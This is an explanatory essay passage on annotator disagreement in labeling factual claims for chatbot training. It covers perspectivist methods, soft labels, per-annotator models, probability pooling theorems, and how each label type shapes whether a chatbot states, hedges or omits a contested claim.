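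The model also does not represent how claims are linked. If the three annotators who judged the clinical trial are estimated to be equally reliable and unbiased, and each claim has even prior odds, estimating p, q and c separately reproduces the contradictory majority labels. A project can avoid this by estimating only p and q and calculating the probability of c from them.

More labels make the ambiguity problem worse. Suppose 100 annotators, each rated 60 percent accurate, split 60 to 40 over the claim about the Security Council. The model treats the 20 extra votes as independent evidence, which gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, that the claim is true. That confidence would be justified if the annotators were making random mistakes about a plain fact, but if they disagree about what "most" requires, a chatbot trained on the estimate will state the claim without qualification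 even though 40 careful people rejected it.

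## Keeping annotators' disagreement in the labels

A project can store the 60 to 40 split on the Security Council claim instead of treating the 40 annotators who rejected it as mistaken. Perspectivism is the view in language technology that annotators' disagreement is information worth keeping rather than noise. Its supporters have developed several ways to train models on unmerged judgments, but have tested them mainly on matters such as offence and irony, and seldom on plain facts.

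### The case against a single correct label

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another mentioned that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT in the Second World War to control the insects that spread typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on this one, because a reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't quite state it. A single label would make the two sentences look equally clear, while the spread of answers shows which is the better training example. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence, far more than most projects pay for.

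They also doubt that detailed guidelines help. In their experience, stricter guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because annotators have to make choices they may not believe in.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. She argues that using a single label removes information from the data, trains the model towards one preferred output, and lowers the model's test score when it gives another reasonable answer.

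Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) make a second argument in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, which is that a trained model repeats the judgments of a few annotators to a very large number of users. If the label is always the majority's, the views of a group that regularly disagrees disappear from the output. They distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. The weak version collects many judgments per item but still reduces them to one label, while the strong version keeps them all during training or testing. Both cost more because each item needs several annotators, and the strong version also leaves developers without a single correct answer to test against.

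### How a model learns from unmerged judgments

**Soft labels.** The simplest method trains a model to predict how the annotators divided. For item i and label c, let p be the share of annotators who chose c and q the probability the model gives it. Training then reduces the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the shares:

loss = − Σᵢ Σ_c pᵢ(c) · log qᵢ(c).

The cross-entropy loss for each item is lowest when the model's probability for each label equals the share of annotators who chose it. If seven of ten annotators call a claim true, the loss is 0.61 when the model assigns "true" a probability of 70 percent and 1.39 when it assigns 99 percent.

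**One output per annotator.** Soft labels don't record which annotator gave which label. Xu and Jurgens describe models that keep this information by giving each annotator a separate output layer. A shared network turns the text x into a list of numbers, h = f(x), and annotator j's layer turns h into q⁽ʲ⁾, the predicted probabilities of that person's answers. The loss sums −log q⁽ʲ⁾(yᵢⱼ) over the judgments yᵢⱼ that annotators gave. The model can then learn that one annotator demands stronger evidence than the others, while still learning about language from everyone's labels. This takes a lot of computation when there are many annotators. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, mention a hate speech dataset with more than 8,000. To reduce the number of outputs, they group annotators who tend to give the same labels and take a majority vote within each group, which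 still discards disagreement inside the group.

**Annotator embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns to represent something, in this case a person. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, describe one such model, AART, which adds the embedding of annotator a to that of text x:

g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a).

All annotators then share one output layer. If that layer is linear, f(a) shifts an annotator's scores by the same amount on every text. This shift can represent an annotator who is strict about everything, but not one who is strict about study methods and lenient about death rates. Another model, Annotator Embeddings, lets the weight of the personal component depend on the sentence, so it can represent both.

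*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide who should judge a new item by allotting seats on a jury to annotators with chosen characteristics. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit those seats from the dataset, predicts each one's answer and averages the answers. The verdict is the median of those averages.

### Why unmerged labels still amount to a vote

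It may seem that a project can avoid choosing an aggregation rule by giving the model every raw judgment. Suppose n annotators judge each claim, and the model sees each claim n times, once with each person's label, but isn't told whose label it is. The loss on claim i is

− Σⱼ log qᵢ(yᵢⱼ) = − n · Σ_c pᵢ(c) · log qᵢ(c),

because n · pᵢ(c) annotators gave label c. This is n times the soft-label loss. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change where it is lowest, so both methods have the same optimum, which is the vote share. Leaving the labels unmerged is therefore an aggregation rule too. It averages the judgments, giving every annotator the same weight, including the careless ones.

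If the number of judgments varies across claims, a claim with ten judgments counts five times as much as a claim with two. This matters when the model can fit some claims better only by fitting others worse. Dividing each claim's loss by its number of judgments makes the two methods equivalent again.

Weak and strong perspectivism are hard to separate. Basile and colleagues describe copying each item once per vote as the easiest form of strong perspectivism, but their summary of methods lists it as weak.

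Averaging the judgments of people who are each consistent gives linked claims labels that fit together. In the clinical trial example, the shares among the three people are 67 percent for p ("the trial was randomised"), 67 percent for q ("deaths fell") and 33 percent for c ("both are true"). But the contradiction returns if a chatbot has to make flat statements and picks the likelier answer each time, because it will then assert p and q and deny c.

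Giving a model the annotator's identity with each label changes the training optimum, because the model learns to predict each person's answers separately. The project then has to combine those predictions when a user asks a question.

### What the tests have found

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report the results of the Learning with Disagreements contest in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of labels on each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. The table gives results for the second task. For the irony and inference datasets, the error is the proportion of labels predicted wrongly. For the other two datasets, it is the average distance from the annotator's actual rating, as a fraction of the scale.

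| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 18,778 | 7,036 | 500 | 500 |
| Annotators | 506 | 872 | 4 | 4 |
| Error of the best system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Error of always predicting the most common label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

The systems did very well on the two small datasets, where the same four people had labelled everything and explained their labels in writing. On the irony dataset, which had hundreds of annotators, only the winning team did significantly better than a program that predicted the same answer for every annotator. Predicting the overall split was easier. The best system's estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple baseline. The three leading teams all predicted each annotator's answer first and then averaged the predictions.

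In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, one of those teams (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed a language model ten of an annotator's earlier labels and asked it to continue labelling in the same way. The model picked up habits such as one person's tendency to choose the middle of the scale, but it often predicted agreement where annotators had split. In one exchange, a post reminisced about the days when Indian rupees were silver, and someone replied "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic, although nothing in its wording marks it as ironic. A model that misses such splits will miss the cases where a second reading matters most. The contest didn't test how well any system predicts people it has never seen, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

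Soft labels help a model match the split among annotators. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, compared them with majority labels on hate speech, abuse, irony and stance, using two language models. Soft labels reduced the distance between predicted and human distributions in all eight comparisons, for example from 0.655 to 0.134 for one model on irony. This is partly expected, because only soft-label training teaches the model to match distributions. Accuracy, measured against the majority label, was higher with soft labels in five comparisons, equal in one and lower in two. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio explain that majority training is hard to beat on this kind of measure because most items in these datasets have a clear majority, and a model does well on those by ignoring individual differences.

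### Separating carelessness from group differences

Training on every judgment preserves mistakes as faithfully as it preserves considered views. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove the first and keep the second. They start from MACE, the model in which an annotator either reports the true answer or falls back on a personal habit. NUTMEG replaces the single true answer with one answer per group. If annotator j belongs to group k, the probability that j gives label t to item i is

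θⱼ · [t = Tᵢₖ] + (1 − θⱼ) · ξⱼ(t),

where Tᵢₖ is the group's answer, the square bracket is 1 if t matches it and 0 otherwise, θⱼ is how often j pays attention, and ξⱼ describes j's habit when not paying attention.

In the Lawson example, annotators in Japan might think of the Japanese company, while annotators in Ohio might think of the older American brand. NUTMEG can then store "true" for one group and "false" for the other, whereas MACE would rate the smaller group as careless.

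Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated annotators, 80 percent of them in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority. Its estimates of how careful each person was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulation favours NUTMEG, because the simulated people fit its assumption that each group has one answer. Small groups need a lot of labels. When the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92 percent accuracy. At 10 percent, even 15 labels weren't enough. Much of the difficulty is that many items get no label from the minority. If one annotator in ten belongs to the minority and five people judge each item, this happens for 59 percent of items (0.9⁵).

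On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority, MACE or raw labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that opinions about offensiveness didn't follow the demographic groups they used.

### The annotators these models predict worst

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, which is the share of other annotators who labelled the same text differently, averaged over texts. Squared prediction error, measured as a fraction of the squared width of the scale, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in this score (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds 250 to the squared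 error, so if the algorithms typically miss one annotator's rating by 20 points, they would miss by about 25 for an annotator whose disagreement score is one standard deviation higher.

Methods meant to preserve unusual views reproduce them less accurately than common ones. Collecting more data from dissenters may not fix this, because the number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference to accuracy. Part of the gap may be harmless, since people who click at random also disagree with others and are impossible to predict, but the study can't separate them from people with stable minority views.

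None of this evidence is about plain facts. The 46 datasets cover subjects such as hate speech, humour, emotion, politeness and social norms. The 40 datasets that Belay and colleagues used, in 18 languages, all cover sentiment, emotion or hate speech. The contest's closest task to fact-checking was inference, where annotators assume that the first sentence is true and judge only what follows from it.

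### Whether a false belief counts as a perspective

Critics of extending these methods to factual claims argue that a person who is wrong about a fact doesn't have a different perspective on it. Most people in the earlier experiment accepted the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, so a soft label would train a model to give most of its probability to a falsehood. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) treats disagreement about facts as a possible sign of error caused by misinformation, misread guidelines or inattention.

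Many perspectivists accept much of this. Plank considers a single label reasonable when annotators largely agree, as with the capital of Italy. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) recommends the weak version for factual coding and the strong version for evaluative tasks such as judging tone. It also warns that the strong version may model noise as if it were a perspective.

Aroyo and Welty go much further, claiming that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The workers in the typhus example disagreed about what a sentence expresses, not about whether antibiotics cure typhus. In another example, medical experts marked a sentence as stating that haemophilia causes a joint disease because they knew this to be true, although the sentence only mentioned a relationship between the two. Aroyo and Welty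 count that as a mistake, which makes sense only if what is true differs from what the sentence says.

Basile and colleagues argue more carefully, using a medical example, that even supposedly objective labels can hide a lot of disagreement. Doctors who look for signs of reduced blood flow in recordings of brain activity agree only weakly (a kappa of 0.29). But a patient either has reduced blood flow or doesn't, so only one answer is correct, and the low agreement shows that the recordings are hard to read. For such cases, Basile and colleagues themselves suggest weighting annotators by reliability, which is close to what latent-truth models do.

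The stronger defence is that many factual claims don't have one clear meaning or one clear standard of proof. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined 1,749 fact-verification items and found 117 mislabelled (6.7 percent) and 159 ambiguous (9.1 percent). Some of the ambiguous items depended on whether a checker may use knowledge missing from the document, such as that H₂O is water. In *AmbiFC* (2021), where annotators compared claims with sections of Wikipedia, splits between "supported" and "neutral" were more than three times as common as splits between "supported" and "refuted" (20,366 against 6,248). Most of these disagreements were therefore about whether a passage gave enough evidence, not whether it supported or refuted the claim. *AmbiFC* nevertheless used MACE to merge the judgments into single labels.

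Both sides can be right about different claims. Once "Lawson" clearly means the Japanese company, the founding date has one correct answer. But users ask ambiguous questions, and a model trained only on the clarified claim may never learn that the name has two meanings. Disagreement can also be informative when the evidence is contested. The studies of ADHD medication have conflicting results, and a split among well-informed annotators reflects that conflict, whereas a split over Philadelphia reflects only how many people know the answer. The case for keeping disagreement therefore depends on its cause, which a vote count doesn't record.

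### Asking annotators for their reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find the cause of disagreement. In the first round, annotators explained their labels, and in the second, they judged all the explanations. A label counts as an error if the people who gave it later reject every explanation they wrote for it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to separate an item's difficulty from lasting differences between annotators, which is possible because the same people judged everything twice.

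Whether a label counts as an error or as legitimate variation still depends on who judges it. In one example, a text stated that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each, and annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5 against it. One annotator called the statement a contradiction because the text gives a price in cents. That annotator later withdrew the explanation, which makes the label an error by the study's definition. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so a vote among them would have kept the label as a legitimate reading.

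The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors instead. GPT-4 did best, well ahead of established error-detection methods but still worse than people, though later models may do better.

For factual claims, the test has a more basic weakness, which is that it misses sincere false beliefs. Annotators recognise their slips when they look again, but someone who believes that Philadelphia is Pennsylvania's capital will write that down as the reason and still accept it a month later. A fact-checking project would therefore have to compare the explanations with evidence, as well as ask annotators whether they still agree with them.

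### Choosing whose answer to give

Even a perfect model of every annotator doesn't determine what a chatbot should say, because the answer also depends on how much weight each group gets. Suppose 80 percent of one group of annotators accept a claim and only 20 percent of another group do. A jury with nine members from the first group and three from the second would average 65 percent in favour. With four from the first group and eight from the second, the average would fall to 40 percent, reversing the verdict even though no annotator had changed their mind. In jury learning, the developer chooses the jury's makeup explicitly. Averaging over all annotators instead weights each group by how many of its members the project happened to recruit.

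A chatbot could instead give each user the answer that similar people would give. That may suit a question about whether a joke is offensive, but on a factual question the chatbot would repeat to each group the misconceptions its members share. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that personalisation changes the problems that disagreement raises without necessarily solving them. Someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable, and projects seldom state those limits. For example, a painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird" but not "cat", so a project that keeps conflicting labels still needs a rule for excluding "cat".

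When a claim is ambiguous, the best reply may be one that no annotator gave. If a user asks when Lawson began, a model could answer that the Japanese company dates from 1975 and the American brand from 1939. A label that is 70 percent "true" and 30 percent "false" doesn't show that the claim has two readings, because the same split could come from annotators who misremembered a date. The model would need training examples that state both readings, and annotators' explanations are an obvious source.

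## Whether a share of votes can serve as a probability

Vote shares follow the rules of probability, which is why soft labels avoid the contradictions that majority labels can produce. But a soft label of 70 percent "true" records the share of annotators who accepted the claim, and that share may be far from the probability that the claim is true.

### Why vote shares fit together

In the clinical trial example, two of three annotators accept p ("the trial was randomised"), two accept q ("deaths fell") and one accepts c ("both are true"). Dietrich and List (2023) use the same pattern of judgments in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*. They write "true" as a probability of 1 and "false" as 0, then take the average.

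| | p | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The share of annotators who accept a claim is the probability that an annotator drawn at random accepts it. If each annotator's judgments could all be correct together, each annotator describes a possible state of affairs. The shares are then the probabilities someone would assign to the claims if they thought these states equally likely. This holds for any number of annotators and any set of claims.

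Vote shares violate only one condition of List and Pettit's theorem, the requirement of yes-or-no output, because a share of 2/3 neither accepts nor rejects p. Dietrich and List cite a classic result, by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway, that a rule for combining probabilities must be a weighted average if it handles each claim separately and preserves unanimous opinions. Statisticians call this linear pooling. For yes-or-no labels, only dictatorship meets the same requirements.

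The guarantee holds only if the same people judge all the linked claims. If separate teams judge them, the shares for p, q and c could be 100, 100 and 0 percent, which can't all be the probabilities of those claims.

### Turning shares back into yes or no

Marking a claim "true" whenever its share of votes is above one half is majority voting, so it brings back the original contradiction. A much higher cut-off can also lead to a contradiction, as the lottery paradox shows. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) discusses a version with a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9999 percent chance of losing, so someone who believes everything that likely will believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but the person knows that one will.

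Dietrich and List prove that the lottery paradox and the voting paradox have a common source. Suppose a method could turn any probabilities into complete and consistent yes-or-no beliefs, judging each claim by its own probability and leaving certainties unchanged. Applying it to a project's vote shares would produce an aggregation rule that treats annotators alike but also meets conditions only a dictatorship can meet. So no such method exists for a set of claims that includes every "and" and "not" combination of two or more unrelated claims.

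Letting the method leave some claims undecided helps very little. If it must still accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts, it can accept only claims with a probability of 100 percent. Dietrich and List find it more promising to consider linked claims together. This makes a voting rule open to manipulation, but that risk presumably doesn't arise when one person or chatbot turns its own probabilities into assertions.

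A chatbot can also avoid the cut-off by saying that the trial was probably randomised and that deaths probably fell, but that the two claims are probably not both true. These statements are consistent, but they are well calibrated only if the vote shares behind them match the chance of being right.

### The share who say "true" and the chance that it is true

Dietrich and List note that shares of support behave formally like probabilities but are "interpretationally different". A 60 percent share is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator says "true". The probability that the claim is true also depends on how accurate the annotators are and whether they make the same mistakes.

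Suppose n annotators judge a claim independently, each is right with probability a, and the claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand. If k of them say "true", the votes have probability aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ if the claim is true and (1 − a)ᵏaⁿ⁻ᵏ if it is false. Dividing one by the other gives

odds that the claim is true = (a / (1 − a))^(k − (n − k)).

If 100 annotators are each right 70 percent of the time and split 60 to 40, the odds that the majority is right are (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one. The exponent is the majority's lead in votes, so the same share can give very different odds in panels of different sizes. The table keeps accuracy at 70 percent.

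| Votes for "true" | Vote share | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 70% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 93% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 84% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 97% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | more than 99.9999% |

With three annotators, the share happens to be close to the probability, but the match disappears with larger panels or more accurate annotators. Researchers who test soft labels on small panels might therefore wrongly conclude that vote shares are well calibrated in general. If each of three annotators is right 90 percent of the time, a two-to-one vote for a claim makes it 90 percent likely to be true, while the share is only 67 percent.

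The calculation fails if annotators share a source of error. Suppose 60 annotators copied their answer from one web page, 40 copied the opposite answer from another, and each page is right 70 percent of the time. The 100 votes contain only two pieces of evidence, which cancel out. The claim is 50 percent likely to be true, and the 60–40 split reflects only how many people used each page.

Even occasional shared errors can make a large difference. Suppose annotators are 70 percent accurate on nine claims out of ten, but only 40 percent accurate on the tenth because the evidence misleads them. A project sees 60 votes for "true" and 40 for "false", and two explanations are plausible:

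- **The claim is true and the evidence is ordinary.** About 70 people should then have said "true", and the chance of exactly 60 is 0.85 percent.
- **The claim is false and the evidence is misleading.** About 60 people should then have said "true", and the chance of exactly 60 is 8.1 percent.

Ordinary evidence is nine times as common, but the split is nearly ten times as likely under the second explanation. The claim is therefore only about 48 percent likely to be true, although the simple formula made it almost certain. When a split is much closer than expected from the annotators' accuracy, there is reason to look for a shared misconception before trusting the majority.

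Vote shares also leave out how sure each person was. If ten annotators are each 60 percent sure of a claim, they may all mark it "true", which makes the soft label 100 percent. Researchers can avoid this by asking for probabilities, but they then have to choose how to combine them.

### What averaging does to combined claims

In *Opinion Pooling* (2025), Elkin and Pettigrew describe three epidemiologists who are 20, 60 and 70 percent sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030. Their average is 50 percent, but in a yes-or-no vote two of the three would probably vote yes, a share of 67 percent. For a single claim, averaging is simple and always gives a result within the range of the individual opinions.

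Averaging causes a less obvious problem when we combine claims. Suppose two equally large groups of annotators judge claims A and B, and everyone considers the claims independent.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Group 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

If A and B were independent, their average probabilities would give "A and B" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But under the averaged opinions, the claims are strongly related. Someone who held those opinions and then learned that A is true would raise the probability of B from 50 to 82 percent (0.41/0.5), although every annotator thinks that A has no bearing on B. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that an average of two opinions preserves independence only if one opinion gets all the weight or both give the same probability to at least one of the claims.

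Whether 0.41 is a mistake depends on why the groups disagree. If one group is well informed about both claims and the project doesn't know which group it is, learning that A is true is evidence that it is group 1. That should also raise the probability of B, so 0.41 is correct. But if A is about ambulance fees and B is about a drug, a group that is right about one may be no more likely to be right about the other, and 0.25 is the better figure.

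### Pooling the premises, or multiplying

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose combining people's probabilities for the basic claims first and deriving the rest. For "A and B", the project also needs an estimate of the correlation between the claims, r, which it could get by combining the annotators' own estimates. The result is

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + r · √( P(A)(1 − P(A)) · P(B)(1 − P(B)) ).

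Everyone here thinks the correlation r is 0, so premise-based pooling gives 0.25. The plain average of 0.41 amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.64. Dietrich and List prove that when the premises are linked in certain ways, their pooled probabilities must be weighted averages in which each person's weight is the same for every premise. Under similar conditions, yes-or-no voting on such premises leads to dictatorship.

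Premise-based pooling, like premise-based voting, can contradict every annotator on a combined claim. Suppose three annotators judge three claims, and each is certain that a different claim is false and the other two are true. Averaging their probabilities gives each claim 2/3. If the project assumes that the claims are independent, it calculates the probability that all three are true as (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. But every annotator is certain that they are not all true, so averaging the annotators' probabilities for the combined claim gives 0.

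Geometric pooling multiplies people's probabilities instead of adding them. For two opinions, the project multiplies the two probabilities for each possible combination of A and B, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, all four combinations come to 0.09 before rescaling and 0.25 after. Geometric pooling therefore preserves independence in this case, though Elkin and Pettigrew note that it doesn't always.

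Its main advantage is that when everyone learns the result of a new study, the project gets the same answer whether it updates the pooled opinion directly or asks each person to update and then pools again. With linear pooling, the two answers generally differ. Elkin and Pettigrew don't consider this a serious fault, because people who had expected the new evidence arguably deserve more weight afterwards.

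Geometric pooling has two drawbacks for labelling projects:

- **The result depends on how the possibilities are divided.** Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who each think that there is a 50 percent chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the project pools "rain" and "no rain", the chance of no rain stays at 50 percent. If it pools "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", the chance rises to about 51 percent.
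- **A single zero is a veto.** If one person gives a combination a probability of 0, the pooled probability is also 0. With yes-or-no labels, any disagreement rules out every combination, so the method gives no answer at all.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) argues for linear over geometric pooling when people judge overlapping claims. Claims taken from one answer usually overlap.

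Neither linear nor geometric pooling increases confidence when independent experts agree. In a case that Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, one doctor is 97 percent sure that a dose is right and an equally qualified colleague is 96 percent sure. Both methods give about 96.5 percent, so the first doctor becomes less sure after hearing a colleague agree. If the doctors have separate evidence and the dose was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, multiplying their odds makes sense and gives 99.9 percent. The vote calculation above also multiplies odds, and both calculations are unsafe if the people judging relied on the same source.

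Annotators who report probabilities can shift the average by exaggerating, as experts can with forecasts. Dietrich and List prove that when judgments cover more than one claim and its negation, any method that prevents this manipulation must either let one person decide everything or sometimes overrule a unanimous opinion. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) reaches a similar impossibility result for geometric pooling under a different definition of manipulation. Plain vote shares don't have this problem, because a "true" vote already counts as 100 percent.

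### When a soft label is a sensible confidence target

A vote share is a sensible confidence target if claims with that share are true about that often. A project can test this on claims with known answers. If 90 percent of the claims with about two-thirds support are true, the target for similar claims should be 90 percent, not 67. Each test claim needs the same number of annotators as the training claims, and the test should include topics on which misconceptions are likely.

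The annotators must also have judged whether the claim itself is true. If they judged whether some web pages support it, the share can't be read directly as confidence in the claim. If they read the claim in different ways, the share partly measures how common each reading is. And if nobody can establish the correct answer, as with the claim about what "most states" say, the project can't check the share against the truth, so it is safer to treat the share as a record of how many annotators accept the claim.

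Correcting the shares can bring back contradictions between linked claims. Suppose the test shows that a share of 2/3 should become 90 percent and a share of 1/3 should become 10 percent. The trial labels would then be 90 percent for p, 90 percent for q and 10 percent for c. But if p and q are each 90 percent likely, then c, the claim that both are true, must be at least 80 percent likely. The project should therefore correct only the labels for p and q and derive the label for c, which is 81 percent if p and q are independent.

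## What each kind of label teaches a model to say

Disagreement among annotators affects a chatbot's users only through what the label trains the chatbot to say. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators accept a claim and 40 reject it. Depending on the kind of label, training may lead the model to state the claim flatly, leave it out or treat it as 60 percent likely. Some of these effects follow from the mathematics of training, and experiments have measured a few of them, mostly in models much simpler than a chatbot.

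### Five targets for one contested claim

When the majority label is "true", the loss is lowest if the model gives "true" a probability of 100 percent. An estimate of the truth based on the votes usually has almost the same effect, because a lead of 20 votes makes the estimate nearly certain unless the method allows for errors that voters share.

Labels for whole answers work less directly. Suppose 60 percent of annotators accept each of two claims in an answer, and people's views on one are unrelated to their views on the other. Only 36 percent accept both, so if annotators approve only answers whose claims they all accept, a majority vote rejects this one. Training then makes the entire answer less likely, including its uncontested sentences, and the model may learn to leave contested claims out. If annotators approve answers that are mostly right, as Zhang and colleagues suspect they do,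 the model learns to state both claims. A model trained on a verdict derived from separate votes on each claim also learns to state both, because each has a majority.

| Label | What training favours | What a user probably reads | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "true" with 100% probability | a flat statement | calculated, and measured in classifiers |
| Vote on the whole answer | answers that most annotators accept in full | a shorter answer, or a flat statement if annotators are lenient | inferred |
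| Verdict derived from claim labels | answers whose claims each have a majority | a flat statement | inferred, with some evidence from factuality training |
| Estimated truth | the estimate, often close to 100% | a flat statement | inferred |
| Soft label | "true" with 60% probability | depends on how developers turn the number into text | measured in classifiers, inferred for chatbots |

### Three ways to express a soft label

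A model can match a 60 percent target by answering "true" in 60 percent of conversations and "false" in the rest. The loss function rewards this when "true" and "false" are the only possible answers. Developers would get the same result by fine-tuning on six examples that assert the claim and four that deny it. In every reply, the model then states its answer without qualification. If it believes the claim, 40 percent of its replies are dishonest because they contradict that belief. If it is unsure, all of them are dishonest because they express more confidence than it has.

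The second possibility is "probably true". This is honest if the model's own confidence is about 60 percent, but the vote share may not match that confidence. A model that knows Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania would be dishonest if it called Philadelphia "probably" the capital because most annotators thought so.

The third is "people disagree", a claim about people. It can be true and sincere, but as a complete answer about Philadelphia it would leave out information the model has. It is a better answer to the claim that "most states" doubt the Security Council's legitimacy, because people disagree about how to read "most" in that claim.

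A soft label alone doesn't teach a model to hedge or to report disagreement. Developers have to include such replies in the training text or reward the model for producing them.

### What experiments with soft labels have measured

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on either the full spread of annotators' answers or the majority label alone. Both conditions used the same pretrained representation of each text or image, and the researchers trained only a small network on top of it, ten times per condition. The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's probabilities match the annotators' shares exactly.

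| | Inference | Politeness | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 3,113 | 3,700 | 1,103 |
| Average annotators per item | 100 | 6.7 | 50 |
| Accuracy with majority labels | 51.8% | 52.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy with soft labels | 55.3% | 52.0% | 78.1% |
| Distance from annotators with majority labels | 0.367 | 0.430 | 0.596 |
| Distance from annotators with soft labels | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on all three datasets and improved accuracy on one. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in distance of 32 percent, but their figures average about 20 percent and show a reduction of 32 percent only for images. Training on soft labels also made the models' uncertainty correlate more strongly with disagreement among annotators, although on the inference dataset the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

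*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that some earlier gains in accuracy may have come from better majority labels rather than from the spread of answers. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving both targets from the same annotators.

A project doesn't need to give the model the percentages. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models had a calibration error of 0.019 whether they received the annotators' distribution as individual hard labels or as soft labels, compared with 0.082 for majority labels. This supports the earlier argument that leaving labels unmerged has the same effect as averaging them.

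"Calibration" can be misleading in such studies. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), the standard calibration score compares a model with the majority label. If 62 percent of people choose an answer and the model gives it a 62 percent probability, the score penalises the model as underconfident. A good score therefore shows that the model predicts the majority label with suitable confidence. It does not show that the model matches the spread of opinion or is right about the world.

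None of these experiments tested what a chatbot writes. Singh and colleagues say that the extension to generative models still needs work.

### Whether reasoning models can tell when people disagree

A model can say "people disagree" at the right time only if it knows which claims divide people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in 60 setups on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. It compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, trained on problems with a single checkable answer, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

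The reasoning models did better than the ordinary models in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons on items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority. When the prompt contained no example labels, the reasoning models' estimates of the annotators' split were off by about 25 percentage points on average. The ordinary models were off by 21 points when told to reason step by step and by 26 when they answered immediately, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. A much smaller model fine-tuned on human labels was off by only 16 points.

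Ni and colleagues suspect training on problems with one correct answer makes models less able to represent several defensible answers. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning models usually assumed all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. The datasets contain no factual claims and the models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for fact-checking or current models.

A model's confidence can also match how likely its answer is to be right without reflecting how much people disagree. In an example from Ni and colleagues, people split 60 to 40 on an item. A model that predicts the majority answer with 100 percent confidence has no calibration error on that item, but its confidence doesn't show that 40 percent of people disagreed.

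### How reinforcement learning sharpens a split

Soft labels keep the 60–40 split in the target, but reinforcement learning can remove it. If 60 percent of annotators prefer an answer that asserts the claim to one that denies it, the reward model's loss is lowest when the first answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the second. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model.

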